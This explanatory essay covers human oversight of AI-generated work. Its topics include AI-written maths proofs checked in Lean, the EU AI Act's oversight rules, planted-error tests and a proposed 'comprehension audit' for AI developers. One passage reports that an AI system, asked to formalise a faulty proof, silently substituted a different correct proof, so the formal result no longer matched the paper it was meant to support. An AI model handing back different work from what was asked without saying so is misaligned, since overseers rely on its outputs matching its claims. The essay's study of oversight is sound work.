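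A reader who asks which numbers satisfy the premise will notice this mistake in seconds. Statements in research are harder to check because they can rest on long chains of definitions, any of which may be slightly off. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a library of formally stated open problems, encourages people to fix the library's "misformalisations". Quanta Magazine reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but that the results were full of errors. In the registry of formal proofs described in *Updates* (2026), software therefore checks the proofs, and human experts can sign off on the statements.

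### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal AI model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At first, about a third of the results had formal proofs. By late November, about 42% of the main results did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, an index of some of the papers).

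In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems, and feedback from experts changed its mind about one it had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Infobae says that outside experts found the sign error, whereas OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

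Lean would reject a wrong sign in a step that matters, so nobody needs to understand the mathematics to catch this error, provided somebody formalises the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof.

For now, formal proofs are also the main reason to believe results that hardly anyone can follow. One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes messages from the first evening by his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, its citations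 often irrelevant, and its central construction unlike anything she knew. She also objected that it relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule this out.

That objection shows what an expert can do that Lean can't. She knew which obstacles a proof of this conjecture has to get past, so she knew what to look for before following the argument. Her objection would be a good reason to doubt the theorem if the paper had no Lean proof. Since it has one, the theorem is very probably true and the objection concerns the explanation.

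Other mathematicians had similar trouble. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Mathematicians normally have good reason to treat confused writing as a sign of a bad proof, but here that surface sign can lead them to reject a correct one.

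### Two different proofs

A Lean proof is weaker support for the paper it accompanies than it seems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning roughly that it stops being well behaved after a finite time. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they contain different arguments.

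They explain how this can happen with a simpler case, in which the task is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof and asked for a Lean version of it. The proof relies on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the factorised form equals −1. Instead of translating the faulty proof, the chatbot returned a correct one that used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which confirmed the theorem but not the user's proof.

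Bastounis and colleagues think the usual procedure encourages this. An AI system writes a formal proof, using the written one as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. The procedure doesn't reward keeping the original argument, and if that argument contains an error, the system has to change it to succeed.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a substantially different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who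 uses the paper's lemma with only four extra derivatives is relying on a claim that this Lean result doesn't support.

They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result is about a method that would work for every text, so it doesn't stop careful people who understand both versions from checking a particular translation. They did this for two passages, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and describe the work as "delicate and highly time consuming".

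### What a checker leaves to people

OpenAI asked experts to do this kind of work after its next big announcement. On 26 October it said that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the formal statement, part of roughly a million lines of Lean code, matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They also said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

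They did understand the problem. When OpenAI first announced the result, Peter Woit complained in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that the company hadn't said what it meant by "existence". He wondered whether the proof covered only a small region of space, which would be much less than the official problem requires. A reader then pointed out that OpenAI seemed to claim the official version. Lean could have accepted a correct proof of either version, so telling them apart took people who knew what physicists want from the theory.

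A checker also can't tell whether a result answers a question worth asking. In an earlier episode, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the website he relied on called a problem open if its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers Bloom had missed. If somebody had translated all ten into Lean, the kernel would have accepted every correct one, but the announcement would still have been wrong.

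People can also misuse a correct result. Another of the October manuscripts gives a way to multiply very large whole numbers with n binary digits in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood for decades. Somebody who knows only the headline might expect faster computers. But Aaronson gives the new running time as about n times log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For numbers with a trillion binary digits, log n is about 40, so the new method is faster by a factor of 40 to the power 0.0000000000001, a saving of less than one part in a trillion. (This ignores constant factors, which could easily make the new method slower.) The theorem describes what happens as numbers grow without limit, and a person needs to understand this to know that it is no reason to replace any software.

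Suppose a batch of AI-written proofs contains 100 errors, 90 in the steps and 10 in the statements or in what people conclude from them. A reader who catches 30% of each kind catches 30 errors. If Lean catches all 90 wrong steps and she catches 30% of the rest, 7 errors remain. Getting better at finding wrong steps would then remove no more errors, while doubling her catch rate on the other kind would remove 3 more. If her employer keeps testing her with planted sign errors, her score will measure a skill it no longer needs from her.

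### Whether a checked result is enough for safety

Many mathematicians think that a proof nobody understands lacks most of its value. The Fields medallist Terence Tao said in a lecture three days after OpenAI's October release that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. The Yang–Mills proof illustrates his point, because it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Balaban didn't finish the problem, but others could learn his methods and extend them, whereas mathematicians who know only that a theorem is true have no method to pass on.

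Someone who cares only about reducing harm can grant that mathematics would be poorer without human understanding and still say that a checked result is enough. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. No human could read that much, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. A human referee could add little to this. Experts often miss errors and disagree about short arguments, so a referee's doubts might only be false alarms.

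The same reasoning applies outside mathematics. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, companies hope to use AI with Lean to guarantee that chip designs and the software in aircraft and nuclear power plants behave as specified. If a proof shows that an aircraft's software can never shut down both engines at once, passengers are as safe as if the engineers understood the proof. A proof is also a better reason to trust a system than a good record, because it covers cases that have never come up.

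This argument is strong, and it seems right about the steps of a proof. If a formal statement captures everything that matters, having a person follow the steps adds little safety, so the statistician would be wasting her week on them.

But a program can work as specified and still fail its users if the specification is incomplete. Suppose a hospital buys a drug pump with a proof that it never exceeds the maximum dose. A pump that never delivers any drug meets this specification. So does one that uses the adult maximum for a child, if the specification gives only one maximum. Someone who knows the patients would notice both problems without reading the proof. Reading a specification is much less work than reading the program, which helps overseers with too little time, but it takes the same kind of understanding.

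Many tasks that people give AI systems have no specification. Software could confirm that a summary of the heart drug trial copies the group sizes from the protocol and that the percentages follow from them. But it can't confirm that the summary includes everything the committee ought to know until someone who understands the trial and the hospital's patients has decided what that is. Writing this down may be as hard as reading the summary carefully.

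With good software, the accountant could therefore do more of the committee's work than she can now. She still couldn't do the statistician's part, because the remaining errors would be in the specifications the software checked against. To test the statistician for that job, the hospital should give her correct proofs of slightly wrong specifications, such as the pump's, mixed with sound specifications that look odd, and see whether she can tell which specifications are wrong.

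## Rules and audits for human overseers

A hospital can choose what to test its statistician on, but for some AI systems the law already sets out what overseers must be able to do. The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if people use it in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, and requires human oversight of every such system. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). A tool that summarises drug trials for a committee may fall outside the high-risk class, but the Act is still a useful place to look for what overseers need.

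### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to deliver a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it, partly for "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system safely, and keep in mind that people tend to over-rely on such systems.

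Understanding and error detection therefore appear in the same clause, with detection as one purpose among others. But this is understanding of the AI system, and the engineer who built the hospital's summariser has plenty of that even if he knows nothing about drug trials. Interpreting the output correctly comes closer to understanding the subject, since explaining what a heart attack rate of 15% means for patients requires some knowledge of trials.

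Article 14 obliges the supplier to make oversight possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't set a standard that any particular person has to reach. Another article obliges the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article mentions an examination or a detection rate. In 2026, EU legislators rewrote the Act's general duty to develop the "AI literacy" of staff. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), organisations don't have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual.

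The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, such as policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second checker who has seen the first one's verdict may simply agree with it.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, the law firm Cooley reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

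### How an inspector could check

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance tests to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an inspector uses a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, has heard about over-reliance and has a stop button. The chair of the hospital committee could meet every item on this checklist and still sign the faulty summary.

Researchers could test overseers by having them monitor a system for a set time and recording whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This is close to a planted-error test, because somebody has to know in advance which outputs are faulty. It is also expensive and requires people trained to run such studies. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. For some duties, such as preventing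 unfair decisions, experts don't agree on what a faulty output is.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would not help with the chair, where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. It might be better to decide when to run an experiment based on how much harm an unnoticed error could do.

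EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes Threat Image Projection, which tests X-ray screeners on the job by inserting fictional threats into their images at unpredictable moments and telling them immediately whether they caught each one. EDPS suggests similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions, because attention drops when real faults are rare. But X-ray screening suits planted errors unusually well, because the examiner knows what a knife looks like and adding one to an image of a harmless bag endangers nobody. Planting a wrong refusal among real welfare claims is riskier, since a claimant could lose money if the overseer misses it.

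An inspector might prefer to use existing records, but these can be hard to interpret. EDPS mentions an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases. Officers who override it exactly when it is wrong would agree with it 95% of the time and correct every error. Officers who override one recommendation in twenty at random would have the same agreement rate but correct only about one error in twenty.

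### An oral examination for AI developers

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose examining people's understanding directly. They worry about companies that use AI to build more AI and whose staff approve work they haven't read. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Existing certificates don't address this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under the international standard ISO 42001, which covers whether a company has processes for managing AI but not whether its staff understand their work.

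The audit applies to anyone who directed a piece of work and accepted the result, however much of it AI did. It would go as follows:

1. Auditors with expert technical knowledge learn how the company works, then follow its releases, experiments and code changes.
2. They choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They choose some pieces at random and others because there are signs that nobody looked closely.
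3. They study the code, results and records without telling the team. They can drop the audit at this stage if they give their reasons in writing, unless they chose the piece at random.
4. They call the team to a meeting at short notice. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work is on hold until it does.
5. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They can use software to find and display things, but not to produce answers.
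6. The auditors grade the team's understanding and write a report, which the team can appeal.

The team doesn't need to know everything equally well. The proposal has three tiers:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design of the work, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model, and why it behaves as it does |

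Because the science is still limited, the last tier doesn't require anyone to explain an AI model better than the field as a whole can.

A team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on each important aspect. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less important part or one that opened up because a colleague left. It fails if it has a significant gap in a central part. The company must then pause work on the piece and not release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Individual employees are not supposed to face any penalty.

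Two fictional cases illustrate the grading. In one, a team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one on to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team leader explains the design well and says the program excludes any training run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where it does this. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that crashed could be selected as the best. Nobody knows whether this has already happened, and the team fails the audit.

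The auditor found this error by asking the leader for a prediction and comparing it with the code, the same way the statistician caught the swapped group sizes. Nobody had planted the error or knew about it. This method has an advantage over planted errors when no answer key exists, but the auditors have to understand the work well enough to ask the right question.

In the other case, an engineer testing a new model sees a result jump by six points. He thinks of three possible causes, reruns the test with different settings, gets a normal result and reports only that one. He can't justify leaving out the first result, but he passes because the grading treats errors of scientific judgement separately from failures to understand. The auditors only recommend more rigour. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly want a failure to mean one thing and want to avoid giving staff a reason to hide mistakes.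 But if another team had sent this engineer a report with the same flawed reasoning, he might well have approved it, so the company learns little from his pass about which errors he would catch.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. Suppose that a share f of all pieces would fail an audit. A piece chosen at random passes with probability 1 − f, and n such pieces all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

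1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 25% of the pieces would fail, the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99%, while 16 audits fall just short of 99%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget, with one failure leading to closer scrutiny.

The same 17 audits are much less likely to detect a smaller problem. They have an 83% chance of finding a failure if a tenth of the pieces would fail, and a 58% chance if a twentieth would. Raising the chance to 99% when a twentieth would fail takes 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues would also rely on warning signs to choose which work to audit. If all 17 audits end in a pass, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 16% of its pieces would fail.

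The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they missed half, a true failure rate of 25% would appear to be 12.5%, and the chance of finding at least one failure would fall to about 90%. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access might miss more than half, which is why the proposal includes a board to supervise them.

### What review records show

Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and comment on each other's changes. For 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open, they compared records from early 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with records from October 2025 to June 2026.

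By the last quarter, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher because some tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, much as before. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes.

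However, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. For changes with no detected AI use, the rate fell from about 4 comments per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026. For AI-assisted changes it was 1.4. Humans reviewed about a fifth of the changes from 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, down from about half in early 2024. Part of this drop reflects which projects were active. In projects active throughout, humans reviewed about 40% of changes in the later period.

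Bodkin and colleagues read the fall in comments as a sign of reduced attention, but their monthly figures suggest a milder interpretation. Among reviewed changes with no detected AI use, comments per change fell only from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.13 in spring 2026, while the average change grew from about 370 lines to 600. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore came from longer changes. There is still reason to worry, because longer changes probably need more scrutiny, but some of the extra lines may be in automatically generated files, which the study also counts.

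These records can't show what reviewers understood. A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who approves it unread. A comment might point out a dangerous flaw or complain about a variable name. If a developer questions an AI agent for an hour before submitting its code, GitHub has no record of it. The records also don't show which changes contained errors, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures can't prove that understanding is good or bad, and would use them only to decide where to look. In their first fictional case, reviewers had approved every change on time and all the automatic tests had passed.

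They also describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues (2026) to check how much human review had been given to defects discovered later. This would connect review with actual errors, but only after the errors had got through.

### A minimum level of understanding

Anyone who wants to stop a release because staff don't understand it needs to say how much understanding is enough. Lin and colleagues (2026) call the minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which Bodkin and colleagues describe as the level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. Lin and colleagues propose periodically testing people's comprehension without AI help and having institutions act when people fall below the threshold. They don't specify how an AI company should apply this, and comprehension audits are meant to fill that gap.

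It isn't obvious that such a threshold exists. In the earlier calculation of remaining errors, an overseer's contribution shrinks gradually as her detection and repair rates fall. A natural dividing line, though, is the point where she adds as many errors by "correcting" sound work as she removes. In the earlier example, with errors in 2% of outputs, she reached it when she spoiled one in twelve of the sound outputs she wrongly flagged. If the AI system improves until only 0.5% of its outputs contain errors and her abilities stay the same, she reaches it at one in fifty. An overseer could therefore drop below the line without getting any worse, so any fixed minimum would need revising whenever the AI system changes.

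Nuclear power is a precedent for testing operators before they start work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators and publishes standards for their examinations. Bodkin and colleagues cite these standards, along with those for certifying pilots, as examples of tests of human understanding. They note that regulators can examine someone on a reactor because engineers know the principles behind it, whereas an AI model's behaviour emerges from training in ways its developers can't determine from the code. The limited tier excuses developers from explaining how that behaviour emerges. This is fair to them, but it means that a team could pass every audit and still not know why its model does something dangerous.

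### Examination or planted errors

The two kinds of test would give different results for the cardiologist, who would do better in the examination, and the accountant, who would do better on planted errors with surface signs. An examination can't measure a lapse like the cardiologist's, because the person taking it knows they are being examined. The programmers who checked an AI agent's code fixed far more silent defects in the second round than in the first, but they would probably have received the same grade both times in an oral examination on Python.

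An audit also grades the whole team, so a member who understands nothing can pass if a colleague answers for him. That makes sense if the two always review work together. If he approves changes by himself, the company needs to know how he does alone, and planted errors can show this. Planted errors are also fairer to people who understand a subject but explain it badly, though Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for nerves, disabilities and second-language speakers.

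Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding a failure if a tenth of the work would fail. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and seven hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. A planted-error test puts more of the work on the reviewer. OpenAI's contractors spent about fifty minutes on each short program, so reviewing 20 programs with planted errors would take one person nearly 17 hours. If she caught half of them, the margin of error on her score would be about 22 percentage points either way. Someone would also have to write the errors and make sure that none of them reached a release. Planting errors among a reviewer's ordinary tasks adds no time for sound items, because she would have had to review those anyway.

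A team could game an oral examination by cramming beforehand or getting answers from an AI system during it. The short notice, follow-up questions and ban on AI help are meant to prevent this. A company could also have one member of each team study the work just well enough to answer auditors. That person would still understand the work better than before, although perhaps too late to have prevented a mistake. Gaming a planted-error test has no such benefit, because a reviewer who flags everything, or learns to recognise the style of the person planting the errors, is no better at catching real ones. Companies can also game this test by planting easy errors.

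If oversight always starts with noticing a mistake, a company can justify halting a release with no known errors only if work nobody understands is more likely to contain unnoticed ones. This is plausible, and the first fictional case illustrates it, but Bodkin and colleagues have no data on whether teams that fail audits release more errors. They cite a study which found that participation in code review predicts how many defects turn up after release, but taking part in a review is different from understanding the code. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. If audits have this effect, they could make people more vigilant even though they don't measure vigilance.

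No company has yet tried comprehension audits, so there are no results to compare with people's scores at catching planted errors. The closest test is Shen and Tamkin's written quiz, which covered concepts and bug-finding, but they didn't report how individual developers' concept scores were related to their bug-finding scores.

The proposed pilot would measure whether auditors agree at least 90% of the time, whether they have enough time to prepare, and whether the review records predict gaps in understanding, but it would not include planted errors either. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit had missed the gaps. Planted errors would help with this. Before each audit, the company could have the same staff review similar work, some of it altered to include errors and some left unaltered. If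 staff with better audit results caught more of the planted errors at the same rate of false alarms, the company would have a reason to trust the audits. If audit results didn't predict how well staff caught errors, the company would need other evidence that halting a release after a failed audit makes anyone safer.
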